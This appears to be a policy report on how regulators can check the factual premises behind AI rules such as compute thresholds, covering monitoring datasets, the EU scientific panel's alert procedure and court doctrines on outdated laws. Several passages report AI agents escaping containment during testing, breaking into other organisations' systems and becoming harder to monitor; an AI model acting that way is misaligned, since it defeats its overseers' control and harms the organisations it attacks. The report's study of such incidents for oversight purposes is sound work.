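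| Known error | Has anyone compared the estimates with true values? | Epoch AI's compute estimates from test scores were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average |
| Independence | Who pays for the work, and who could suffer from the result? | DeepSeek's own tests showed V4 Pro matching two-month-old models, while CAISI's showed it matching one eight months old |
| Stable definition | Does this year's figure measure the same thing as last year's? | Between two editions of Epoch AI's capability index, the gap between o3 and GPT-5 fell from about 6 points to under 3 |
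| Legal route | Does anyone with power over the rule have to respond to the finding? | The EU's AI Office has to decide what to do about a formal alert from its scientific panel |

These properties can conflict. Researchers who wait for full information make smaller errors but publish older figures, and a test that never changes eventually becomes too easy. The most important property depends on the use. An early warning can be rough if it comes quickly, because a false alarm leads only to a closer look. A figure that could change who has legal duties needs a known margin of error, and it has to reach somebody who can change the rule.

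### Comparing the datasets

Epoch AI tracks models, companies and chips. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task they can complete. Stanford University publishes the AI Index, a yearly statistical report on AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, rates AI on nine human abilities, such as language and problem-solving, with five levels for each. The British and American institutes, AISI and CAISI, test individual models.

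| Source | Premises it can help test | Who pays | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, models | Compute separates the most capable models; few developers are at the frontier | Donors and clients, including AI developers | Continual, but the last full count above 10^25 operations is from mid-2025 |
| Epoch AI, companies and chip use | Few developers can train frontier models; revenue marks a well-resourced developer | As above | Chip-use figures for December 2025 came out in September 2026 |
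| METR, time horizons | The technology changes slowly enough for yearly review | Mainly donors | As new models come out |
| Stanford AI Index | Broad trends in the number of developers and the gap between open and closed models | Stanford and outside sponsors | Yearly |
| OECD capability indicators | The broad pace of change | Member governments | First published in 2025, with updates planned |
| AISI and CAISI reports | Followers take long enough to catch up; weights stay closed; tests reveal what a model can do | The British and American governments | When they test an important model |

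Coverage is best for the leading companies. Epoch AI (2026) made the very frontier its priority for 2026, with "less intense focus on non-frontier AI development". This focus suits measurements of the leaders, but it will tend to make a database undercount a compute threshold's false alarms.

Epoch AI also keeps data on companies' revenue, funding, staff and compute. These data could be used to test the premise that revenue above $500 million indicates that a developer is well resourced.

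The chip-use data need more care because they can show that a developer could pass the American threshold of 10^26 operations, but not how often it has done so. Developers also use their chips to run experiments and answer users' requests. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power that five developers use, none of them Chinese. At the end of 2025 OpenAI had the most, equivalent to about 1.74 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, and SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, had the least, at about 615,000. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second, so at 40 percent of capacity SpaceXAI's chips together would reach 10^26 operations in about five days. All five developers could therefore pass the threshold easily.

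Epoch AI publishes a 90 percent interval for each developer, and its width depends mostly on what the company discloses. OpenAI has published its total power capacity, and the top of its interval is about 1.7 times the bottom. The ratio is 2.5 for Google DeepMind, because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips among the laboratory, cloud customers and other uses. The figures were also more than eight months old when they came out, in a year when OpenAI planned to triple its spending on compute.

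METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's time horizon as the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long skilled people take. In a report on the skills that models need for AI research, METR (November 2026) found that the horizon on its largely software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months and had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on a newer, harder set.

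That rate is a tenfold increase each year, so a yearly report such as the AI Index can be badly out of date before its next edition. But time horizons are also limited as evidence about a law, because they come mostly from software work and a model that succeeds half the time may still be too unreliable to cause a particular harm. METR has also replaced some of its tasks, so a regulator comparing figures from different years would have to check that they are based on the same set of tasks.

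The OECD's ratings are too coarse to distinguish a frontier model from one six months behind, since both could be at the same level. They are better suited to tracking which human abilities AI comes to match over longer periods.

Epoch AI's independence is harder to judge, because it works for some of the companies it measures. In 2025 OpenAI commissioned a set of research-level mathematics problems from it, and xAI and Google DeepMind paid it to evaluate their models on mathematics. Google DeepMind also commissioned the paper that led to Epoch AI's capability index. Epoch AI discloses its funders, clients and conflicts of interest, so a regulator can at least see where bias might arise.

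The sources also depend on one another. METR funded Epoch AI's work on a software benchmark, and the AI Index commissioned data from Epoch AI. If all three reported the same trend, a regulator would have fewer than three independent confirmations of it.

AISI and CAISI rely less on developers' word because their own staff run the tests. AISI tests models before and after release and shares its testing software, Inspect, according to a talk summarised in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level*. Outsiders can use Inspect to run their own tests. The two institutes choose which models to test and when, so their reports don't form a regular series.

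No law provides a direct way for these datasets to reach anyone who can change a rule. They can reach the EU's AI Office through its scientific panel, whose alerts may include information that panel members have gathered themselves.

### What public data miss

The biggest gap in the evidence concerns unreleased models. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones. According to the article, many employees no longer believe the strongest can be released safely, and staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

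If the leaders did that, the public figures would become misleading. Suppose a leader's internal models kept improving while its best public model stayed the same. An open-weight developer would eventually overtake the public model, and the measured lag would disappear even as the true gap grew. Fewer new frontier models would be released, though the leaders might be training as many as before. A regulator could wrongly conclude that the frontier had slowed down and become crowded.

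Evaluators with access to a company's internal data can correct this only to the extent that they can publish their evidence. METR had such access at Anthropic for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, but the redactions leave readers unable to check how METR reached its estimate.

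A short statement about redactions would help readers decide how much to trust such a report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted. A regulator could require the same statement beside every figure that rests on confidential evidence.

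Some capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. A task that takes a skilled person 27 hours fills more than three working days, so timing people on it costs much more than timing them on a one-hour task. METR found that models now usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks, which leaves fewer people to compare them with. An indicator could therefore stop producing readings just when the technology is changing fastest. A monitoring plan should treat a missing reading as a warning and name a second measure to use when the first stops working.

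### Mandatory reports and embedded evaluators

Developers already have many of the figures that outsiders try to estimate. A law could require them to report, for every model above a certain size, its training compute at each stage, the date it first reached a named capability, and whether anyone outside the company can use it. The regulator could then publish totals, such as the number of unreleased models above 10^26 operations. With so few companies at the frontier, even totals might reveal something about each one, so some figures would have to stay confidential or be published after a delay.

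Reports alone don't show whether the figures are right. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter from three civil-society groups, joined by researchers and two members of the European Parliament. The signatories argue that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute use and test results.

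METR's earlier work for Anthropic shows what a reviewer with confidential evidence can do. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed a section of the company's February risk report about AI that automates AI research, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, METR thought a survey of how staff used the model provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic shared an internal review, some results of its monitoring for signs of faster research, and details of the survey. METR also drew on five passages missing from the public report.

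The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, describes embedded evaluators, outside experts who have employee-like access to a company's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. They could confirm how much compute a training run used, or find out that a model had reached a dangerous skill months before its release. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that the company gave six METR staff this kind of access that month. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

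The AI Office will hold a workshop on the subject in January 2027. It has asked experts whether evaluators should see models that a company uses only internally, on what grounds a provider might redact or delay a report, and whether reports should indicate how redactions affect the conclusions. It has also asked about rotating evaluators and cooling-off periods, presumably because people who work inside a company for months may come to share its outlook.

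The AI Office is separately working on a way to score outside evaluators for their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports that experts from 19 organisations discussed a proposal in July 2026. They supported it overall but raised some concerns, and the AI Office says its views may still change.

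Each approach makes up for a weakness of the other. An evaluator inside one company can't count the developers at the frontier, but can measure how accurate that company's reports are. A regulator could send evaluators to a few companies, measure the typical error and apply it to all the other companies' reports. Neither approach covers developers outside the law's definitions, so the public datasets would still be needed to identify capable models below the threshold.

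### How the EU scientific panel raises an alert

Unlike the datasets, the EU's scientific panel has a legal route to a regulator. The Commission appointed its 60 members on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). They serve two-year terms that the Commission can renew. Most work in universities. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel. Its main tasks include advising on how to classify and evaluate general-purpose models and alerting the AI Office to systemic risks, according to its page on the Commission's website.

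Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can send a "qualified alert" on either of two grounds. It may have reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. The alert has to give the relevant facts, the panel's reasons and a contact at the provider. The procedure appears in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025):

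1. Any member can start preparing an alert without asking the Commission.
2. If members need confidential documents, a rapporteur (a member appointed to lead a task) can ask the AI Office to obtain them from the provider. At least a third of the panel, or 20 of its 60 members, must agree. The AI Office can refuse.
3. The panel votes. An alert needs a simple majority of all members, which means 31 votes.
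4. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers to request information, evaluate the model or ask the provider for changes. If it decides against all of these, it closes the alert.

The two-week period starts only when the alert is complete, and the AI Office can ask for more information before then. The European Commission's *Recital 163* describes alerts as triggering follow-ups such as investigations, but under Article 90 the Commission only "may" use its powers. The only firm duty is to consider the alert and reach a decision.

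Two details make members less likely to start alerts on their own initiative. The Commission pays experts only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so a member who noticed a problem and began an alert would be unpaid for that work. Members can vote for an alert without the Commission's help, but they may need that help to get confidential evidence, because the Commission appoints the rapporteurs.

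### Whether an alert can reach a premise

Both grounds for an alert concern a particular model, while a premise concerns models or developers in general. An alert can therefore provide evidence about some premises, but no one is required to draw a general conclusion from it.

The compute premise is one example. DeepSeek-R1 was about as capable as OpenAI's o1 but took well under 10^25 operations to train. If a similar model appeared today, the panel could send an alert on the second ground, and the Commission could then designate the model as having systemic risk (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026). The threshold would stay at 10^25, so the next such model would need another alert.

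The panel can issue an alert to warn that the threshold has missed a dangerous model, but it has no grounds for one to report that 30 models above the threshold are ordinary. It also can't use an alert to report that there are now too many developers for the AI Office's staff to handle, or that followers now catch up within four months, unless it can tie the point to a model that poses a concrete risk.

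After AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape while their developers are still testing them. If it doesn't, the panel may be unable to send an alert about such a model, even though these escapes would undermine the premise that risk arises mainly after release.

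The existing rules let the panel include in an alert any other information it considers relevant, so it could state which premise the case bears on and how many earlier cases supported the same conclusion. An alert about a third missed model in a year would then be harder to treat as a one-off.

A published opinion would suit most premises better than an alert. Members can also begin tasks other than alerts on their own initiative, and the secretariat must publish the panel's opinions unless they would disclose confidential information. The panel could issue a yearly opinion on whether 10^25 operations still separates the most capable models from the rest. Unlike an alert, an opinion has no deadline for a response.

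### The panel's first six months

The panel has had some influence without an alert. On 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. They discussed incidents in which developers lost control of models, the difficulty of monitoring newer models, and AI systems that help build better ones.

Members then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The AI Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether it had affected the EU, and what they had changed as a result. Uuk notes that it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. That question bears on an assumption behind much of the law, that developers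 can see what their models are doing.

The panel first met in person on 23 November. The AI Office briefed members on its first enforcement actions and invited them to propose topics for future work. They discussed initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The Commission's account lists no work on the compute threshold, though members could propose it.

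No qualified alert had become public by early December 2026, and the account of the November meeting mentions none. The panel may still have sent one, because the list of documents that the secretariat must publish does not mention alerts. The AI Office could therefore receive an alert and close it without outsiders knowing.

The AI Office has also begun to brief its other advisers on changes in the technology. On 16 November it presented a review of capabilities, incidents and automated AI research to the Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society. Two days later the AI Board, made up of the member states, heard a similar review at its meeting. If the AI Office repeated these reviews on a schedule and compared them with a written list of premises, the process would come close to what Leveson calls assumption checking.

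### International bodies that can only inform

The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, reviews research for governments on what general-purpose AI can do, the risks it poses and how to manage them. Its second full edition came out in February 2026. In a session that Digital Watch summarised, a speaker called Nelson said a report of this kind offers a "ground truth" and deliberately avoids policy prescriptions. Bengio argued in the same session that the risk of each capability should be assessed separately, because general-purpose models can be strong in one skill and weak in another.

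Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly heard a briefing on the panel on 19 June 2026, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary* (2026). Another United Nations transcript shows that the co-chairs presented a preliminary report shortly before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. All 193 member states were invited to the Dialogue, and Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the report as informing it.

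| Body | Latest result | What a finding obliges anyone to do |
|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | Questions for OpenAI and Anthropic in autumn 2026 | The AI Office must decide on an alert within two weeks, but can close it |
| International AI Safety Report | Second edition, February 2026 | Nothing |
| UN scientific panel | Preliminary report, mid-2026 | Nothing, though governments discuss it |

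Both international bodies can still help to test a premise. When estimates conflict, as they do on how fast training becomes more efficient, a regulator can cite a range that experts from many countries have accepted instead of choosing a study itself. But neither body checks the premises of particular laws. Someone at the regulator would have to notice that a finding contradicted a premise and persuade colleagues to act, unless a law required a review after such a finding.

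According to Uuk, the EU has backed a proposal by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for a stronger international organisation to monitor AI safety.

Agreement between the three existing bodies is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Bengio belongs to all of them. Markus Anderljung, another member of the EU panel, told Epoch AI that its work is among the sources he cites most often. A regulator who finds the same claim in Epoch AI's data, an EU opinion and a UN report should check whether all three rely on the same estimate.

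### Whether panels are too slow or too close to industry

The EU panel's first year supports the complaint that panels are slow. In July 2025, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would rely on alerts from the panel to monitor models until the Commission's full powers began in August 2026. The panel had no members yet. The Commission had called for applicants only the month before (European Commission, *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel*, 2025), and it appointed members ten months into the twelve-month gap before those powers began.

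The panel responded slowly to the summer's incidents at first, then faster. Stan reported on 28 July 2026 that an OpenAI agent had hacked Hugging Face days earlier. The special meeting came more than ten weeks later. Within seven weeks of that meeting, the Commission reported that the panel members' questions had gone to the companies. Most of the delay so far has come from setting up and convening the panel, and a standing schedule could reduce it. The rules also allow the panel to adopt a silence procedure for votes, in which a proposal usually passes unless someone objects in time.

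The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report publish too rarely to give early warning. The Safety Report added two shorter updates in late 2025, between its first and second editions, evidently to address this problem.

Before the EU panel existed, Kai Zenner, a European Parliament adviser who had worked on the AI Act, worried about who would sit on it. In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025) criticised the member states for insisting on national quotas, and doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus could each supply an expert on the most advanced models. He wanted people with direct experience of testing such models, and accepted that many of the best would have links to industry, as long as enough members had none.

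The final list has at least one expert from every EU country, including Malta and Cyprus, and several of the evaluators Zenner hoped for. Marius Hobbhahn, who co-wrote the proposal to classify models by their test scores, co-founded the evaluator Apollo Research. Hjalmar Wijk co-wrote METR's original paper on time horizons. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), Apollo and METR both have agreements to assess the company from the inside. The panel's rules bar members from working for a provider or having a contract with one if this could affect their independence. The rules don't specify how close a member may be to an organisation with such an agreement, but the Commission publishes every member's declaration of interests.

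Members may also have links to campaigners. The vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, has led The Future Society, one of the groups behind the November open letter calling for full enforcement of the Act. The panel has made too few public decisions to show whether these links affect its judgement. Its one known contribution was to ask two leading developers awkward questions.

When the panel monitors the assumptions behind rules, its dependence on the Commission may matter more than its links to companies. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, both part of the Commission, run the panel's secretariat. The Commission appoints the rapporteurs, and the AI Office decides whether to close an alert. This arrangement is workable when the panel is questioning a company's model, but more awkward when the evidence suggests that the Commission's own threshold no longer works, which is when Leveson would want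 an independent monitor. As an inexpensive safeguard, the AI Office could publish each year how many alerts it received and closed, and its reasons for closing them.

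## When changed facts oblige lawmakers to revisit a rule

Experts can report that a premise has failed, but their report does not change the rule. Some laws require someone to review them. If a law has no such requirement, a person who thinks a rule has lost its factual basis can ask the legislature or agency to change it and, if that fails, go to court. Courts in the United States and Germany accept that a law that was valid when passed can become invalid if the facts change, though they seldom find that this has happened.

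### Rents and filled milk

The leading American case concerned rents in Washington, D.C. The First World War had brought a sudden influx of government workers, and in 1919 Congress passed an emergency act regulating the city's rents. The act was due to expire after two years, but Congress extended it. In May 1922 Congress declared that the emergency still existed and extended the act again, until 22 May 1924. In August 1922 the city's Rent Commission cut the rents at the Chastleton, an apartment house. Its new owners sued that October, arguing that the emergency had ended.

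In *Chastleton Corp. v. Sinclair*, decided in April 1924, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the US Supreme Court that a law depending on a certain state of facts "may cease to operate" if the facts change. He added that courts should respect what a legislature declares about present conditions but need not accept an obvious mistake, and that a declaration about the future is only a prediction, which events can prove wrong.

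Holmes had little doubt about conditions in 1924, because the government by then needed far fewer workers. He wrote that if the only question were whether the act was still in force, the Court would have to say it was not. But the commission's order covered rents from March 1922, so the Court sent the case back for a lower court to find out how scarce housing had been then. The owners had waited almost eighteen months for this ruling, and the act had only a month left to run.

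Fourteen years later, in *United States v. Carolene Products Co* (1938), the Supreme Court confirmed the principle that a company may challenge a law by showing that the facts behind it "have ceased to exist", but made the principle hard to use. Judges may ask only whether any facts, known or reasonably assumed, could support the law. If the question is debatable, the legislature decides it. The case concerned a 1923 ban on the interstate shipment of "filled milk", in which vegetable oil replaces the milk fat. Prosecutors had charged the Carolene Products Company with shipping Milnut, a mixture of condensed skimmed milk and coconut oil. The Court upheld the ban because congressional committees had concluded that filled milk caused undernourishment, especially in children.

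The Court added that it would have presumed such facts even if Congress had stated none. For ordinary American business regulation, this weakens the objection that stating a rule's premises invites lawsuits.

A later challenge succeeded 34 years after the first had failed. In *Milnot Co. v. Richardson* (1972), a federal court in Illinois held that the ban could no longer rationally apply to the product, because companies could by then lawfully sell very similar imitations of milk.

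### An outdated formula for voting rights

The Supreme Court deferred much less to Congress in a 2013 case about the coverage formula in the Voting Rights Act of 1965. The Act required certain states and counties to get federal approval, called preclearance, before changing their voting rules. The formula originally covered places that had used a literacy test or similar device in November 1964 and had voter registration or turnout below 50 percent in that year's presidential election. Congress meant the requirement to last five years but kept renewing it. In 2006 it renewed the requirement for another 25 years without changing the formula, so coverage still depended on data from the 1960s and early 1970s.

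Conditions had changed a great deal by then. In Alabama, the gap between white and black voter registration fell from 49.9 percentage points in 1965 to 0.9 in 2004. The Attorney General objected to 14.2 percent of proposed voting changes in the first decade of preclearance, but to only 0.16 percent in the decade before the 2006 renewal.

In *Shelby County, Alabama v. Holder* (2013), the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to strike down the Voting Rights Act formula that determined which jurisdictions needed federal preclearance to change their voting rules. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that current needs must justify current burdens. Congress had compiled thousands of pages of evidence before renewing the Act, but had not used them to write a formula based on present conditions. The majority declined to update the formula itself and left that to Congress. Preclearance formally survived, but the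 dissent pointed out that it could not operate without a formula.

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the four dissenters, argued that the decision belonged to Congress. Its committees had held 21 hearings, and the renewal had passed 390 to 33 in the House and 98 to 0 in the Senate. She thought the better figures showed that preclearance was working, and compared ending it to throwing away an umbrella in a rainstorm because you are not getting wet. She also saw a catch-22 in requiring as much evidence of discrimination as Congress had in 1965, because opponents could say there was too little evidence to renew a law that worked, and there would be little reason to keep one that didn't.

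Roberts answered that if supporters could always credit good behaviour to the law's deterrent effect, no record, however clean, could count against the law.

When a rule is monitored by counting harm, a low count can mean either that the danger has passed or that the rule is preventing harm. Counting attempts as well helps to tell these apart. Ginsburg did this when she cited the hundreds of discriminatory changes that preclearance had stopped since the previous renewal. The majority's comparison of covered states with the rest of the country is also useful, although it can't show what the covered states would have done without the law.

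*Shelby County* probably does not help companies much. The majority relied on the equal sovereignty of American states and stressed that the Voting Rights Act was extraordinary legislation. A company challenging an ordinary regulation would still face the lenient test of 1938.

### Agencies that refuse to reopen a rule

American agencies have less freedom than legislatures because they must give reasons for what they do. Any interested person can petition a federal agency to issue, amend or repeal a rule, as the Congressional Research Service's *Petitions for Rulemaking* explains. The agency must consider the petition and respond within a reasonable time, but doesn't have to grant it. The petitioner can ask a court to review a refusal.

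In 1972 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted cable television rules based on a compromise between broadcasters, cable operators and copyright owners, on the ground that the compromise would help Congress pass a new copyright law. Congress revised the copyright laws in October 1976. Six weeks later the FCC turned down Henry Geller's petition to reconsider the rules, saying that the petition contained no evidence on whether they were still justified.

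Geller had long missed the 60-day deadline for challenging the 1972 rules directly. But in *Geller v. Federal Communications Commission* (1979), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, treated the FCC's refusal to re-examine the rules as a new decision that it could review. The judges held that the FCC, not Geller, had to find out whether the rules still served the public interest now that its only stated reason for them was gone. They cited *Chastleton*, reasoning that if a statute can lose its validity in this way, a regulation can too. They did not rule that the cable rules were bad, and they let the FCC choose how to carry out the inquiry.

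The same court soon called this precedent limited. In *WWHT Inc v. Federal Communications Commission* (1981), it said that a court may force an agency to begin making a new rule if "a significant factual predicate" of an earlier decision has disappeared. Otherwise, it would overturn an agency's refusal to make a rule only in the rarest and most compelling circumstances. The judges also repeated several good reasons an agency may have to wait, taken from an earlier case, including that a technology may be developing so fast that a rule would be out of date before it took effect.

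The regulation of show horses came closer to the monitoring that Leveson proposes. Some trainers of Tennessee walking horses hurt the animals' front legs to make them step high in the ring. Congress banned the showing of horses injured in this way, and the Department of Agriculture prohibited leg chains above eight or ten ounces, depending on the horse's age. It allowed lighter chains because tests at three clinics seemed to show that they were harmless. The department also commissioned a university study of the practice, and said in 1979 that it would consider banning all such devices if the practice continued. It had thus recorded its premise, arranged a check and named a possible response, but it had not committed to act.

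The study ended in December 1982 and found that ten-ounce chains caused lesions and bleeding, while chains of up to six ounces did no harm. Officials had drafted stricter rules that year but held them back to see whether the industry would regulate itself. In 1984 one of those officials admitted in a letter that the permitted weights seemed inconsistent with both the law and the research.

The American Horse Protection Association sued, and in *American Horse Protection Association, Inc. v. Lyng* (1987) the D.C. Circuit wrote that judges should be especially alert when someone asks an agency to change a rule because of "a radical change in its factual premises". The department had answered the study in two sentences that gave no reasons, and the court found this inadequate. The court declined to order a new rule, because judging the study was the department's job, but it told the department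 to explain itself properly or start work on a new rule.

The department still did not act, and a lower court sent the matter back again in 1988. The department set a six-ounce limit in February 1989, more than six years after the study ended. The association then argued for banning the devices altogether, since even light ones might encourage trainers to use painful chemicals. The D.C. Circuit rejected that argument in *American Horse Protection Association, Inc. v. Yeutter* (1990), deferring to the department because the study had found the lighter chains harmless.

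A more recent case followed a similar course. The FCC last updated its limits on human exposure to radio waves in 1996. It opened an inquiry into them in 2013 and decided in 2019 to leave them unchanged. In *Environmental Health Trust v. Federal Communications Commission* (2021), the D.C. Circuit found that the FCC had not properly explained why the limits protected people from harms other than cancer. The court also rejected other conclusions based on the premise that exposure below the limits is harmless, in a passage reproduced in NATOA's *DC Circuit Decision in RF Case*. The FCC then had to provide a better explanation, which need not lead to new limits.

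Courts say that challengers rarely win such cases, but a success rate is harder to give. Walters (2019), who traced every petition to three agencies from 2000 to 2016, wrote that there was very little general knowledge of how petitions work in practice. One petition did play a critical role in a victory for challengers, the Supreme Court's 2007 decision that forced the Environmental Protection Agency to act on climate change. Challengers must also meet the rules on standing, which limit who may sue. Savitz argues in *Adjudication Hiding in Plain Sight* that courts are wrong to apply these rules to people whose own petitions an agency has denied.

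### The German duty to observe and improve

Germany's constitution may oblige the legislature to reconsider whether to keep a law if developments nobody could foresee later cast decisive doubt on the law's basis. The Federal Constitutional Court set out this principle in its 1978 *Kalkar* judgment, which upheld the Atomic Energy Act of 1959 as an adequate legal basis for licensing a fast breeder reactor.

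The judges also approved of how the Act dealt with change. It required the precautions that current science and technology made necessary, and they thought this protected people better than rigid safety rules would have.

The court applied similar reasoning to forecasts in its *Co-determination* judgment of 1979. A 1976 law had given employees half the seats on the supervisory boards of companies with more than 2,000 workers. Companies and employers' associations objected that this would violate their property rights and make businesses harder to run, but the law was too new for anyone to know its effects. The court held that parliament may act under uncertainty if its forecast is defensible and draws on the information available. How strictly judges examine the forecast depends on the subject, how much anyone can know about it, and the importance of the rights at stake. If the forecast proves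 wrong, parliament may have to correct the law.

German lawyers describe the resulting obligation as a duty to observe and improve legislation. It goes further than the American cases because parliament must keep monitoring a law after passing it, but it is difficult to enforce. In a 1981 decision on aircraft noise, the court said it could find a breach only if a law had evidently become constitutionally intolerable and the legislature had still done nothing or had taken obviously wrong steps. It ruled against the people who had complained about the noise. The duty also has no general timetable, and no body is assigned to do the monitoring.

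### New evidence in EU law

The EU's Court of Justice has given the EU institutions a comparable responsibility. Its 2006 judgment in *Agrarproduktion Staebelow* concerned a rule requiring farmers to have cattle killed if they belonged to the same cohort as an animal with BSE, or mad cow disease. The court held that the institutions must ensure the rules change when new evidence alters the understanding of a risk or shows that milder measures would contain it. This responsibility falls to the Commission in particular, because it proposes legislation.

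The judges nevertheless upheld the rule. EU courts allow the institutions wide discretion in complex matters such as public health. They also generally assess a forecast by the information the institutions had when they adopted the measure, which makes it harder to challenge an old rule with new facts.

### Compute thresholds in court

If a developer challenged an American state's threshold of 10^26 operations by arguing that the facts had changed, a court would probably apply the 1938 test. The state would only have to show that it is at least debatable that compute still helps to identify the most advanced models. The evidence so far is enough to show this. A challenge would be even less useful to someone worried about a dangerous model below the threshold, because striking down the threshold would not extend the law to that model.

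In the EU, a challenger could cite the AI Act's requirement that the Commission amend the 10^25 figure "when necessary". The Commission would still have wide discretion to decide when an amendment is needed.

Delays like the one in the horse case would also do more damage. Even if the compute needed for a given capability only halved each year, a threshold left unchanged for six years would be 64 times too high to catch every model with that capability.

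Litigation works better when a government has written down its reasons. Geller won because the FCC had stated in 1972 what its compromise was for, and the horse association could point to the clinic tests the department had relied on. If a regulator published its premises and its latest measurements, judges could check them if it refused to act. Somebody has to take those measurements at the time, because a court looks at the facts only after someone sues and may then have to reconstruct conditions from years before, as in the rent case.

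## Designing review triggers

A review trigger is a stated date or finding that requires a named body to reconsider a rule. It can start a review before anyone has to petition or sue a government. The triggers in current AI laws differ in who has to act, what they must do and by when, but under all of them the old figure stays if nobody acts.

### The mechanisms in force

| Law | Who acts, and how | By when | If nobody acts |
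|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51(3) | The Commission must amend the compute threshold by delegated act "when necessary" | No date | 10^25 stays |
| EU AI Act, Article 112 (yearly check) | The Commission must reassess the lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses | Every year | The lists stay |
| EU AI Act, Article 112 (full review) | The Commission must evaluate the whole Act | 2 August 2029, then every four years | The Act stays as it is |
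| California SB 53 | The Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update three definitions | 1 January 2027, then every year | 10^26 and $500 million stay |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | The legislature can pass an amending act | No date for changing the figure | 10^26 stays |

A delegated act lets the European Commission change a secondary part of a law without new legislation. The European Commission's *Article 97* gives the Commission this power over the compute threshold for five years from 1 August 2024. The power then renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council opposes the extension. Under the amended text published by the Council of the EU (2026), a new threshold takes effect if neither of them objects within three months, or within six if either asks for more time. This process starts only if the Commission decides to change the threshold.

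The periodic reviews in the European Commission's *Article 112* are poorly suited to this threshold. The yearly check does not cover it. By August 2028 the Commission must evaluate whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources, which is relevant to the assumption that there are few enough developers to supervise. The first review of the whole Act is due a year later, more than five and a half years after lawmakers agreed on 10^25. It does not have to examine the threshold specifically.

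EU lawmakers used an evidence trigger elsewhere in the same law. Since the 2026 amendment, the AI Office can close certain investigations by making a company's commitments binding. It may reopen the case after "a material change in any of the facts" behind its decision. This trigger doesn't depend on a scheduled date, but the AI Office can still leave the case closed when the facts change.

California's yearly report comes closest to a dated trigger for a compute threshold. The report has no force in New York or Illinois, so if California changed its threshold, the three laws would cover different models until the other two states passed amendments. Illinois bill SB3312, which would have set up a similar review, stalled in committee. New York quickly replaced the RAISE Act's spending test, which shows that a legislature can act fast when it wants to.

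### The EU threshold from January 2025 to November 2026

In a document dated 20 January 2025, the French government urged the Commission to update the threshold and the related criteria by 2 August, when the duties for model providers would begin, as Bertuzzi and Comte (2025) reported in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*. The same document called for a pause in new EU legislation, so France evidently saw updating the threshold as part of carrying out the existing law.

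Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that by July the Commission had scheduled a briefing for member states on the update, at an AI Board meeting on 18 September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission preferred to keep the question separate from its wider effort to simplify digital rules.

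The duties began in August 2025 with the threshold unchanged. In early February 2026, the Commission listed its priorities for the year in an internal note seen by the news service MLex. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), the priorities included a review of the compute threshold, but the Commission had moved criteria for systemic risk down the list. Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, although observers expected tens of models to pass it in the coming months.

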